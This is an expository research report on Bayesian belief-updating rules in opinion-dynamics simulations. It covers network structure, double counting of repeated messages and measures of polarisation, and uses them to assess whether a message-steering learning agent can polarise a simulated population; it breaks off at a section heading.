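# Bayesian belief updating from repeated social messages, and whether a learning agent can use it to polarise a population

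## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they hear from one another. Researchers simulate a population by giving each member a starting view and a rule for revising it, then joining the members in a network that carries messages between them. In one family of models, the members hold their beliefs as probability distributions and revise them after every message using a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Researchers can use such a model to study what happens when somebody steers the messages. Nayak, Hosseinalipour and Dai (2019), in *Smart Information Spreading for Opinion Maximization in Social Networks*, tried this with a program that learns where to send one side's messages, and they concluded that it "can polarize the opinion of the population". The question is whether a learning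 program can do that, and what "polarize" must mean for the answer to be yes.

### Hearing the same thing from three friends

Suppose a town is arguing about a new tram line, and Maya, who lives there, has no view. Over three days, three friends each tell her the tram is a good idea. How much she should shift towards supporting it depends on whether they made up their minds separately or all read the same post, and she probably doesn't know which.

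Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. Suppose Maya starts at even odds that the plan is good, and suppose a friend will recommend a good plan two times in three and a bad plan one time in three. After the first remark, the probability that the plan is good is the chance of "good plan and recommendation" divided by the chance of a recommendation of any kind:

(1/2 × 2/3) ÷ (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

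Each further independent remark doubles her odds, so three remarks in total raise them from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 8/9. But if all three friends were repeating the same post, the second and third remarks gave her no new evidence, and her probability should have stayed at 2/3.

To get this right in a real network, Maya would need probabilities for everything her friends might know and say, and for who talks to whom. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, calls full Bayesian modelling like this possible but extraordinarily difficult, and most researchers give their simulated people a cruder rule. Nayak and colleagues use a compromise in which a duplicate (a further copy of the same message) doesn't change the opinion, but a new message on the same side counts in full, even if it came from the same source as the last one. So one organisation with enough new messages can have the same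 effect on Maya as many independent friends.

The models represent her belief as a distribution rather than the single probability used so far. The distribution is a curve over the range from 0 to 1, higher at values she finds more plausible. Two positive numbers fix the curve, and they are easiest to read as the amounts of evidence she has collected for and against the view. Azzimonti and Fernandes (2022), in *Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization*, give the example of one person with 2 units for and 8 against, and another with 8 for and 2 against. A person's opinion is the share of the evidence that favours the view, so the first person's opinion is 0.2 and the second's is 0.8.

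The total matters as well as the share. A person with 1 unit of evidence on each side and a person with 50 on each side both have an opinion of 0.5. If each receives one more message in favour, worth one unit, the first person's opinion rises to 2/3 and the second's to only 0.505. The total is the person's belief strength, and a model that stores only the opinion loses this difference. With more than two competing sides, or message classes, the scheme keeps one number per class. Statisticians call the two-sided curve a Beta distribution and the many-sided one a Dirichlet distribution. The update rule determines how much one message counts for and how fast old evidence fades.

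### Who hears whom

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. Most nodes here are listeners, which are simulated people who receive messages, update a belief and may pass messages on. A few are sources, which keep sending new messages and never change their view. A fixed source follows a set rule, such as sending to a neighbour at random.

Two network features, hubs and clustering, matter throughout this report. A hub is a node with far more links than most. Clustering is the tendency of a person's friends to be friends with one another. Researchers measure it by finding the share of each node's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other, then averaging over all nodes.

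In an Erdős–Rényi random network, every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. With 1,000 nodes and about six links each, that chance is roughly 0.006, so two friends of the same person almost never know each other, and there are almost no hubs. Watts and Strogatz's small-world network starts from a ring in which each node is linked to the two nearest nodes on either side. Three of the six possible pairs among those four neighbours are linked, so the clustering is 0.5. The model then redirects a few links to random nodes. These shortcuts bring distant parts of the ring close together and preserve most of the clustering, but they don't create hubs.

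Hubs need another mechanism, which Barabási and Albert described in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. Their network grows one node at a time by preferential attachment, meaning that the probability of a new node linking to an existing one is proportional to the number of links the existing node already has. Early nodes therefore tend to gain more links than later ones and keep that lead. In the long run, the share of nodes with k links falls roughly as 1/k³, so nodes with 20 links are only about eight times rarer than nodes with 10. When Barabási and Albert kept the growth but made new nodes link at random, the heavy tail of well-connected nodes disappeared. Nayak and colleagues ran their program on preferential-attachment networks of 1,000 and 10,000 nodes, with three links per new node.

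They also used part of Facebook's friendship network. The dataset, SNAP's *Social circles*, was collected from survey participants through an app. It combines ten ego-networks, each consisting of one person, that person's friends, and the links among those friends. The combined network has 4,039 nodes and 88,234 links, or about 44 links per node. Its clustering is 0.6055, and no two nodes are more than eight steps apart. The friendships are real, but they are hardly a fair sample of Facebook. The ten people at the centres are hubs by construction because they are linked to all their friends. This also raises the clustering, since any two of their friends who know each other form a triangle with them.

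The four networks are useful to compare because they differ in hubs and clustering. The Erdős–Rényi network has no hubs and little clustering, the small-world network has clustering but no hubs, the preferential-attachment network has hubs but little clustering, and the Facebook network has both.

### A program that learns where to send

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, without anyone supplying the right answers. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. For a program that steers messages, the state might be the current beliefs of nearby listeners, the action might be choosing who gets the next message, and the reward might be how much that person's opinion moved.

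Nayak and colleagues imagine a node with two neighbours. One is easy to persuade but has only a few stubborn friends, while the other is hard to persuade but knows many people who are easily persuaded. A program that looks only one step ahead always picks the first neighbour, because the immediate reward is higher, and does worse over a longer run.

Q-learning handles this by keeping an estimate, called a Q-value, for every pair of state and action. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus the reward expected later if all later choices are good, with later rewards reduced by a discount. After each attempt, the program moves the old Q-value part of the way towards the value suggested by the result. Suppose the Q-value for writing to the well-connected but hard-to-persuade neighbour is 0.10. The program tries it and gets a reward of only 0.02, but the best option from there has a Q-value of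 0.20. With a discount of 0.9, the value suggested by this attempt is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.20. If the program moves halfway, the new Q-value is 0.15, so writing to that neighbour has become more attractive despite the low immediate reward. The program should also sometimes try options that look worse, because its estimates may be wrong.

Nayak and colleagues use a reduced form of this, without states, in which neighbouring nodes exchange their estimates. Their program also influences where its messages go after it sends them. It attaches a recommendation to each message, and listeners who forward the message follow the recommendation about whom to send it to. Messages from rival sources move through the network at random. The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes other models, in which the users themselves learn whether to ignore, reshare or reply. Below,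 "learning agent" always means the program that steers messages.

### Where the question came from

The oldest approach models opinion change as averaging. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) describes the French–DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. Under very weak conditions, everybody ends up agreeing. The model is easy to analyse, but it cannot easily account for lasting disagreement and does not represent how strongly people hold their opinions.

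A second strand came from economics in 1992, when Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, asked what happens when rational people learn from one another's choices. Zollman illustrates the result with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, then they take turns announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. If the first three people say "red", a fourth who has drawn two blue marbles and one red will say "red" too, and so will everyone afterwards. The group can settle on the wrong colour even though each member has reasoned correctly.

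Azzimonti and Fernandes combined the two strands in a 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2022. Their simulated people hold Beta-distributed beliefs about a true state of the world. They learn partly from honest signals and partly by averaging in their contacts' beliefs. Two bots, which have opposite agendas and do not learn, constantly send biased information to the minority who cannot recognise them as bots. On a network built to resemble Twitter, substantial misinformation and polarisation arose when only 15% of people believed the fake news.

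Nayak and colleagues kept the listener whose belief is a probability distribution, but allowed more than two message classes and made one of the sources a learning agent. They also left out the honest signals, so nothing in their model pulls opinion towards a truth. Their engineering paper is about advertising and campaigns, and its stated aim is to win people over.

Since then much of the work has moved to language models. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* that numerical rules treat two posts with the same stance alike, even when one is calm and the other abusive. In the newer simulations a language model plays each user, writing posts and deciding how the user's stance changes after reading one. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites work by Piao and colleagues in which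 polarisation emerged among thousands of such agents, while *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites debates run by Cau and colleagues that drifted towards agreement. The study closest to the present question is *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, in which Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) planted up to six manipulators in simulated networks and found that they raised polarisation considerably. The manipulators followed fixed rules and were most effective when spread over communities on both sides of the argument.

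### Two meanings of "polarise"

That last detail exposes a difficulty with the 2019 claim. If a hundred listeners all start with an opinion of 0.5 and all move to 0.9, the population has made a one-sided shift, with no more disagreement than before. If fifty move to 0.1 and fifty to 0.9 instead, the average is still 0.5, but the population is now divided into two camps.

Nayak and colleagues use "polarize" to mean pushing everyone's opinion towards the same extreme. Their program is designed to maximise the sum of everyone's opinions of the program's own class, which is highest when every opinion equals 1 and nobody disagrees. Shirzadi and colleagues use "polarization" for a population that settles into several distinct opinion groups, so they would call that end state consensus. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, treat consensus, extremeness, fragmentation and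 polarisation as four separate outcomes. Zollman remarks that the word "polarization" covers a large cluster of concepts.

The answer can change from yes to no depending on what "polarise" means. In Azzimonti and Fernandes's small examples, a society influenced by a single bot ends up misinformed but not polarised, while polarisation lasts when two opposed bots each have a following. This suggests that a lone persuader, however clever, is poorly suited to splitting a population. But a campaign that stalls halfway may leave the people it reached on one side and everyone else on the other, so a program built to shift opinion in one direction could still cause division as a by-product.

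This report starts with the update rule, because it determines how far a message can move a listener. It then introduces a measure that distinguishes a shift in the population's beliefs from a split. Next come simulations with only fixed sources, which provide a baseline for the learning agent because a population may shift or split without one. The report then describes the agent's decision problem and its results on random networks and the Facebook network. In these runs the agent is rewarded for winning people over, and the section after them considers an agent rewarded for dividing people. The final sections cover the limits of the agent's control, compare the simulated listeners with real people and language models, and assess the claim that a learning agent can polarise a population.

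## Choosing how simulated people update on messages

In the rule that Nayak and colleagues use, two numbers determine how Maya responds to messages about the tram line. The forgetting factor, f, is the fraction of her old evidence that she keeps from one time step to the next. The trust weight, w, is how much evidence she counts one incoming message as. At each step she updates her evidence for every message class separately:

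new evidence for a class = f × old evidence for it + w × number of messages received for it

As before, her opinion of the class is its share of her total evidence.

Suppose Maya starts with one unit of evidence for the tram and one against, with f = 0.95 and w = 1. After one message in favour, she has 0.95 + 1 = 1.95 units for and 0.95 against, so her opinion rises from 0.5 to 1.95/2.90 = 0.672. If a new message in favour arrives at each of ten steps, her evidence in favour grows to 8.62, her evidence against fades to 0.60, and her opinion reaches 0.935. But if all ten messages are copies of one post and she notices this, only the first counts, and her opinion stays at 0.672.

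Her belief strength still falls as the copies arrive, with her total evidence dropping from 2.90 after the first copy to 1.83 after the tenth. Forgetting shrinks the evidence on both sides in the same proportion, so it never changes an opinion by itself. But a new message against the tram would now lower her opinion to 0.427, compared with 0.493 if it had arrived straight after the first copy. Listeners who hear nothing new therefore keep their opinions but become easier to sway.

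One message moves a listener's opinion a fraction w/(fS + w) of the way towards 1, where S is the listener's belief strength before the step. The first message moved Maya's opinion 34% of the way from 0.5 to 1.

### Why counting can be Bayesian

Adding up messages looks cruder than Bayes' rule, but for one particular question the two are identical. Suppose Maya thinks of messages as random draws from a large pool, in which an unknown share x favours the tram, and she wants to estimate x. If she has a units of evidence for and b against, the height of her Beta curve at x is proportional to

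x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1)

If the true share is x, the chance that the next message is favourable is also x. When a favourable message arrives, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the old curve by x, which gives x^a × (1−x)^(b−1). This is the Beta curve for a + 1 units for and b against, so she only needs to add one to a count. Her opinion is the mean of the curve, which is a/(a + b) when the counts are a and b.

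The Dirichlet distribution works the same way with more classes. It has one factor for each class, and each message raises the power of its class's factor by one. Statisticians call such distributions conjugate, meaning that the belief keeps its mathematical form and only the powers change. Updating 10,000 listeners therefore takes little computation.

The updates match Bayes' rule exactly only when f and w both equal 1. With a trust weight of 0.5, a message counts as half a draw. Forgetting discards evidence that an ideal reasoner would keep unless she thought the pool was changing. When forgetting brings both counts below 1, the Beta curve rises at both ends, as if a listener who had forgotten nearly everything expected the pool to be almost entirely on one side or the other. This doesn't affect the simulated opinions, which depend only on the counts.

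### Where opinions settle

Suppose Maya receives n messages of some class at every step. Her evidence for it stops changing when the amount she forgets, (1 − f) × evidence, equals the amount she gains, w × n. It therefore settles at

evidence = w × n / (1 − f)

The factor w/(1 − f) is the same for every class, so it cancels when she computes each class's share of the total. Her opinion of a class therefore tends to the message share, the fraction of the messages reaching her that belong to that class. With three messages for the tram and one against at each step, f = 0.95 and w = 1, she ends up with 60 units for and 20 against, an opinion of 0.75. With w = 0.1, she ends up with 6 and 2, and her opinion is still 0.75.

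Her starting belief fades too, because only a fraction f^t of it remains after t steps. Half has gone after 14 steps at f = 0.95, and after 7 at f = 0.9. At f = 0.99, about 37% remains after 100 steps, the length of the 2019 runs. If f = 1, she never forgets the starting evidence, but the new evidence eventually outweighs it. Her belief strength then grows without limit, and each message moves her less than the one before. With forgetting, her belief strength levels off, so she stays open to persuasion however long the run lasts.

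Nayak and colleagues drew each listener's forgetting factor at random between 0.9 and 1 and each trust weight between 0 and 2. They describe listeners with low trust weights as stubborn, but a low trust weight only makes the starting belief larger relative to the messages, and the starting belief fades. For example, a listener with a trust weight of 0.1 who starts with one unit on each side always has the same opinion as a listener with a trust weight of 1 who starts with ten units on each side and hears the same messages. Lasting disagreement in this model must therefore come mainly from people hearing different mixes of messages.

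A small change to the rule removes this result. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, let evidence fade towards its starting value instead of towards zero:

new evidence = starting evidence + f × (old evidence − starting evidence) + w × evidence in the message

If a listener starts with belief strength S₀ and hears one message per step, her opinion settles at a mixture of the starting opinion and the message share. The starting opinion keeps the weight

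S₀(1 − f) / (S₀(1 − f) + w)

for good. With the values that Akbar and colleagues used, f = 0.7 and w = 1, this weight is 0.23 for a listener who starts with a belief strength of 1 and 0.83 for one who starts with 16. Suppose the stubborn one starts with an opinion of 0.2 and then hears nothing but favourable messages. She settles at 0.34, whereas a listener in the 2019 model would go to 1.

Akbar and colleagues tested their rule on 20 language-model agents who debated whether a fictional town should expand its railway. The model wrote each agent's remarks, and a second step turned each remark into a number for the update rule. They put stubborn agents at the two extremes and more flexible ones in between. Disagreement lasted when f = 0.7, with a variance in final opinions of 0.053. When f = 1, the variance fell to about 0.0001. Forgetting preserved disagreement here because it pulled agents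 back towards their initial opinions, whereas in the 2019 model it erases those opinions. A researcher who chose the 2019 version for a population with deep loyalties would therefore overstate how far a campaign could move it.

### Listeners pass on what they agree with

The steady state assumes a constant mix of messages, but in a network the mix each person receives depends on other people's opinions. Each listener in the 2019 model has a feed of the last 20 messages she received. In one step out of ten, she sends a personal message that doesn't affect anybody's opinion. Otherwise she picks a campaign message from the feed at random and forwards it with a probability equal to her opinion of its class.

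Suppose 60% of the messages in Maya's feed favour the tram, and her opinion has settled at 0.6. She picks a favourable message 60% of the time and forwards 60% of those, so 36% of her picks are favourable messages that she forwards. She picks an unfavourable message 40% of the time and forwards 40% of those, which gives 16%. Favourable messages therefore make up 0.36/0.52 = 69% of what she passes on. If another listener heard only from people like Maya, his opinion would settle at 0.69, and 84% of what he passed on would be favourable. At the next link in the chain, the figure would be 96%, because each link squares the ratio of favourable to unfavourable messages.

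The effect is weaker in a network than in a chain, because most people hear from several others and some hear directly from sources whose output never changes. But committed listeners also forward more. Maya forwards 52% of the campaign messages she picks, while a listener whose opinion and feed are both at 0.96 forwards 92%.

An early lead can therefore grow even without a learning agent. The feedback tends to shift the whole population towards one side if that side leads everywhere, and to divide the population if different sides lead in communities that rarely exchange messages.

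Forwarding also allows sudden changes that the belief update alone would rule out. Akbar and colleagues proved that their population has no tipping point, because each update is a weighted average of the old opinion, the starting opinion and the message. When they raised the share of agents who never changed their minds from 5% to 40%, the majority's opinion rose smoothly. They point out that tipping needs a nonlinear step in the model. The 2019 model has one, since both the feed and the forwarding probability shift towards the leading side. A small difference in the starting mix can therefore decide which side wins. An experimenter who kept the counting rule but made people forward everything would lose this effect.

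### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Maya and two friends each have one independent piece of evidence, worth odds of 2:1 that the tram is a good idea. If they share their odds and multiply them, all three correctly reach 8:1, as in the earlier tram example. If they then share their new odds and multiply again, they reach 512:1 (8 × 8 × 8), a probability of 0.998, although nobody has learned anything new.

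*Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) sets out this rule for any number of people. Each person multiplies her neighbours' beliefs together, after dividing each one by the common starting belief so that the starting belief counts only once. The rule assumes that the neighbours' private signals are independent, which is true only in the first round. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) calls this kind of double counting persuasion bias or correlation neglect. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) still uses the independence assumption in its model, where people who discuss the risk of a harmful event treat one another's posts as independent draws and get no direct evidence about the event.

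*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) showed that when people fail to allow for repetition, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected he is, not only on how accurate he is.

Influence also comes to depend on volume. Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles (2022), in *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall*, compare an ideal listener with one who sometimes forgets that she has already heard from a source. Each source has a single piece of evidence and keeps repeating it. The ideal listener adds up the evidence of every source she has heard from at least once, so her belief stops changing when she has heard from them all. The forgetful listener recognises a source with probability

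messages from it / (messages from it + r × messages from everyone else)

where r measures how much other messages interfere with her memory. Whenever she fails to recognise the source, she counts its evidence again.

For example, when r = 1, an organisation might send a simulated person three messages a day while three residents send her one each. In the long run, she recognises the organisation half the time, so she counts 1.5 of its messages a day as new. She recognises each resident one time in six, so she counts 0.83 messages a day from each as new. The organisation therefore has 1.8 times the influence of a resident, although each has only one piece of evidence. Unless the two sides balance exactly, her belief drifts towards certainty, possibly about the wrong answer. In an experiment by Sassine and colleagues, human participants also overcounted repeated messages, but only mildly.

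Nayak and colleagues' listeners ignore duplicate messages, which solves only part of this problem. They must recognise every message they have seen, even while the evidence from those messages fades. Each source still produces two distinct messages per step, or 200 over a run. If all 200 express the same opinion from one organisation, an ideal reasoner would count that opinion once. This matters for judging the learning agent, because its advantage comes from getting more of one source's messages to more people. The experiment would test the agent more strictly if a source's later messages counted for less.

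Listeners in the 2019 model also ignore why a message reached them. Each listener has a trust weight and applies it equally to every sender. Maya doesn't consider that a friend mostly forwards messages he agrees with, and she doesn't treat his silence as a sign that he disagrees. A message that has passed through 20 people counts as much as one straight from the source.

In the 2019 model, that last simplification does no harm, since messages never change as they are passed on. But suppose each retelling had a one-in-ten chance of turning support into opposition or the reverse. After 20 retellings, a message would be right only 50.6% of the time. According to *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026), a Bayesian who knows the error rates can still learn from enough such messages. If she doesn't know them, she can't tell whether a small surplus of favourable messages comes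 from the truth or from a bias in the retelling. As the chains of retelling grow longer, her belief returns to its starting point however many messages she receives. The same messages would change the counting listener's belief a lot.

Another remedy is to have the simulated people exchange arguments. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) simulates people who pass on separate arguments for and against a claim. The strength of an argument depends on how much more likely it is to be available if the claim is true than if it is false. A listener who already knows an argument has no reason to change her belief when she hears it again, even in new words, and a weak argument changes her belief less than a strong one. However, the researcher must specify how all the arguments bear on the claim and on one another.

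### Averaging opinions

The simplest alternative, the French–DeGroot averaging described earlier, dispenses with messages and works directly on opinions:

new opinion of person i = T_i1 × opinion of person 1 + T_i2 × opinion of person 2 + …

T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights sum to 1. If Maya's opinion is 0.2 and her two friends' opinions are 0.6 and 1, and she gives herself a weight of 0.5 and each friend 0.25, her new opinion is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

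People need very little information to follow this rule, and researchers can often work out the result without a simulation. The rule can even lead a crowd to the truth. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Jackson and Golub (2020) start with people who each have an independent, noisy estimate of some quantity. Repeated averaging brings everyone in a large society to the right value if and only if the influence of the most influential person approaches zero as the society grows. A source that keeps everyone's attention would violate that condition.

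But averaging can't combine evidence as Bayes' rule does. Maya and her two friends, each at 2/3, would stay at 2/3 for ever, when the right answer is 8/9. Averaging also usually removes disagreement, so a study that relied on it could find lasting division only by adding people who never change, or groups that don't listen to one another. The lecture notes *Learning and Networks* point out that the process can fail to converge, though. If two people each give all their weight to the other, they swap opinions at every step.

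The counting rule comes close to averaging in the long run. Once Maya's belief strength has levelled off, each step's messages make up a fraction 1 − f of her evidence, so at f = 0.95 she gives 5% of the weight to the latest messages and 95% to her previous opinion. The rules differ mainly early on, when belief strengths vary, and in what people respond to. A program that steers messages has much more scope to influence people under the counting rule, because they respond to the messages their friends send rather than to what their friends think.

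### Choosing between two options

Martins (2007), in *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems*, starts from what people can observe. Maya can see whether a neighbour has a pro-tram sign in the window, but not how sure the neighbour is. She assumes that each neighbour picks the better option with some probability q above 1/2. If p is her probability that the tram is the better option, then after seeing one supporter it becomes

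pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The arithmetic is easier with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each supporter adds ln(q/(1 − q)) to the log-odds and each opponent subtracts the same amount, which is 0.847 for q = 0.7. The three friends in the first tram example follow this rule with q = 2/3.

Martins placed 2,500 people on a 50 × 50 grid, half leaning each way, all with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. At first, a single observation could change anyone's mind. He then repeatedly picked a person at random and let one neighbour influence them. After an average of 800 updates each, the grid had divided into stable regions of opposite views, and many people were around 800 steps from switching. With q = 0.7, those people gave the opposite view a probability of about 4 in 10^295.

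Along a straight border between two regions, each person has three neighbours who agree and one who doesn't, so on average even people at the border become more certain. The population splits into camps without any source or learning agent. If somebody added a learning agent to this model and found extreme opinions at the end, the update rule could have caused most of them.

The counting rule gives very different numbers from Martins's rule. Suppose Maya starts neutral and sees 75 neighbours in favour and 25 against. Under Martins's rule with q = 0.7, the 50 extra supporters lead her to put the probability that she is wrong at about 4 in 10^19. If she instead counts without forgetting, starting from one unit on each side, her opinion is 76/102 = 0.745.

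This is because the two listeners are answering different questions, as Martins (2024) explains in *Agent Mental Models and Bayesian Rules*. "Wishers" want to know which of two options is better, and a steady majority of reliable witnesses should make them nearly certain. "Mixers" want to know the best blend of the two, and for them a 75% majority suggests a blend of about 75%. The wisher's rule suits a question with one right answer, while the mixer's rule suits one such as how to divide a transport budget. The tram debate could be either, so the researcher has to decide what an opinion of 0.75 should mean.

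A study that only recorded which side people preferred might miss the difference. Martins notes that preferences evolve in much the same way under both rules, although mixers never reach the same extremes. This similarity disappears if mixers forget. After 800 messages in favour, a wisher needs 800 opposing messages to return to neutral, as does a mixer who remembers everything. A mixer with f = 0.95 who receives one message per step changes sides after 14 opposing messages. If mixers forget, the two rules would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a campaign's effects last.

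Wishers overcount too. Maya's neighbour may support the tram because of her sign, and she takes his support as independent confirmation. Martins found that agreement reinforces beliefs less in a version of the model where people allow for their own influence on others. When people assume their influence is very strong, the model behaves like the older voter model, in which people copy a neighbour.

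### Judging the sender

None of these rules protects Maya against a liar who sends a great many messages. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, have listeners judge how honest each speaker is before they update. Their simulated people gossip about one another's honesty, and each keeps a Beta belief about everyone else, based on counts of apparently honest and dishonest statements. When a message arrives, the listener works out its credibility, the probability that the speaker meant it honestly:

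c = 1 / (1 + R × (1/h − 1))

Here h is her estimate of the speaker's general honesty, and R is how many times more likely this message would be if the speaker were lying than if he were honest. If R = 1, the credibility equals h. A more surprising message has a higher R. With h = 0.8 and R = 4, for example, the credibility is 0.5. Sometimes she can tell that the speaker is lying, and the credibility falls to zero.

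The listener then mixes two beliefs, the one she would hold if she accepted the message and the one she held before:

new belief = c × (belief after counting the message) + (1 − c) × (old belief)

Maya replaces the mixture with the closest single Beta curve, so she again stores only two numbers. If she starts with one unit on each side and a message is worth one unit, fully accepting it would move her estimate to 0.667. With a credibility c of 0.8, her estimate moves to about 0.63, and with 0.2 to about 0.53. She also updates the speaker's record, adding to the honest side in proportion to c and to the dishonest side in proportion to 1 − c.

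This rule is the obvious choice for studying deception, and Kainz and colleagues use it to study a dishonest agent that tries to influence a whole network. It limits how much a source can achieve just by sending more messages, since a source that listeners catch lying loses influence. But it needs a separate record for every pair of people, and it can also divide people in another way. When a message clashes with what Maya believes, she finds it less credible and trusts the sender less, so she finds his next message less credible too. In related models described by Martins, where people infer how reliable others are, opinions behaved much as they do when people ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own. When people also judged one another by their positions on other issues, opinions became more clustered.

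Listeners in the 2019 model have no such defence. They accept messages from every sender, count each new one as fresh evidence and gradually lose their starting beliefs. This makes them unusually easy to persuade by sending many messages, so a learning agent that succeeds with them might do much worse with people who remember their starting beliefs or distrust persistent campaigners. The model may also understate division, because its listeners never turn against a source for pushing too hard.

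## Choosing a measure of polarisation

At the end of a simulation, the researcher must summarise thousands of listeners' opinions in a few numbers. The same run can count as polarisation or as agreement, depending on which measures she chooses.

Suppose the town with the tram debate has 100 residents, half with an opinion of 0.4 and half with 0.6. A campaign could produce a one-sided shift, with all 100 at 0.9. It could also produce an even split, with 50 at 0.1 and 50 at 0.9, or a lopsided split, with 10 at 0.1 and 90 at 0.9.

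### Mean, variance and extremity

If n residents have opinions x₁ to xₙ, their mean opinion is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the one-sided shift and to 0.82 in the lopsided split. It stays at 0.5 in the even split, so it does not show that beliefs have changed.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = ((x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / n

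At the start everyone is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01. It falls to 0 in the one-sided shift and rises to 0.16 in the even split. In the lopsided split, 90 people are 0.08 from the mean and 10 are 0.72 from it, so the variance is 0.0576. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the town is at 0 and half is at 1.

Extremity is the average distance from neutral:

extremity = (|x₁ − 0.5| + |x₂ − 0.5| + … + |xₙ − 0.5|) / n

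Extremity rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in all three outcomes, so it can't distinguish a town that agrees from one that has split. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore report both variance, which they call "polarization", and extremity, which they call "extremization". They measure opinions from −1 to 1, so their variances are four times as large as on the scale used here, and their extremities twice as large.

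### Disagreement between people who know each other

None of these numbers depends on who talks to whom. Chen and Rácz (2020), in *Network disruption*, add one that does, taken from *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017):

disagreement = sum over all links of w × (difference between the two linked opinions)²

Here w is the strength of the link, from 0 to 1. Suppose the evenly split town has 300 links, all of strength 1. If the links formed at random, about 152 join opponents, and the disagreement is 152 × 0.64, or about 97. If only 15 links join opponents, the disagreement is 9.6. The variance is 0.16 in both cases.

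Low disagreement across links can therefore mean either that people agree or that opponents have no contact. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues cite a model by Coscia and Rossi in which users drop contacts whose opinions differ too much from their own, which increases polarisation. A researcher who measured only disagreement across links could mistake this separation for agreement.

Chen and Rácz define polarisation as the variance multiplied by the number of people, so the even split scores 16 in a town of 100 and 1,600 in a town of 10,000. Researchers comparing networks of different sizes should use the variance itself and the average disagreement per link.

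### Grouping into camps

Suppose 50 residents hold a belief of 0.1, 25 hold 0.8 and 25 hold 1. If the last two groups both move to 0.9, the three factions become two camps of 50, each in full agreement, but the variance falls slightly, from 0.165 to 0.16.

The economists Esteban and Ray designed an index in 1994 that rises in such cases. They assumed that a person's antagonism towards someone else grows with the distance between their positions and with the number of people who share her own position. The index adds this up over all pairs of groups:

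index = K × sum over all i and j of pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Group i contains a share pᵢ of the population and has opinion yᵢ. The exponent α, which lies between 0 and about 1.6, sets how much extra weight large groups get. K is a scaling constant, chosen here so that the index equals 1 when half the population is at 0 and half at 1. With α = 0.8, the merger at 0.9 raises the index from 0.66 to 0.80. With α = 0, the index would be a multiple of the average gap between two people's opinions, and the merger would not raise it.

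The table compares the measures on the tram town. It assumes that links form at random and uses α = 0.8.

| Opinions | Mean | Extremity | Variance | Disagreement per link | Esteban–Ray index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 50 at 0.4, 50 at 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| One-sided shift: 100 at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split: 50 at 0.1, 50 at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
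| Lopsided split: 10 at 0.1, 90 at 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.0576 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

By the last three measures, the one-sided shift removes polarisation and both splits increase it. Extremity is the only measure that rises as much in the one-sided shift as in the even split.

The Esteban–Ray index has a weakness in simulations because it treats people as members of the same group only if their opinions are identical. If the evenly split residents stayed very close to 0.1 and 0.9 but no two had exactly the same opinion, the index would drop from 0.80 to about 0.035. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (Crespo and Raventós-Pujol, 2025) gives a milder example, in which there are three equal groups and the people in the middle one move to positions very near the two ends. The index falls whenever α is at least 0.3, even though the middle has emptied. Squaring the distances correctly ranks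 the society with the empty middle as more polarised, but it wouldn't help when every opinion is unique.

Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, avoid this problem by sorting opinions into five equal bins, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour". The result depends on where the bins begin and end. If half the town is at 0.41 and half at 0.59, everyone is in the neutral bin and the index is 0. If the halves are at 0.39 and 0.61, they fall in bins centred on 0.3 and 0.7, and the index is 0.40. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, extended the approach to smooth distributions of income, which avoids bins. However, anyone who estimates a smooth curve from individual opinions still has to choose how much to smooth.

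Some researchers look only for two peaks in the distribution. One common statistic, kurtosis, equals −2 for any two equal camps, whether they are at 0.4 and 0.6 or at 0.1 and 0.9. Another, the bimodality coefficient, often misclassifies lopsided, single-peaked distributions as two camps, according to *Quantifying Polarization* (2025). A one-sided campaign can easily produce that shape, with most listeners near 1 and a tail of people still moving towards it, so the bimodality coefficient is a poor choice for judging such a campaign.

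### Checking the measures against expert judgement

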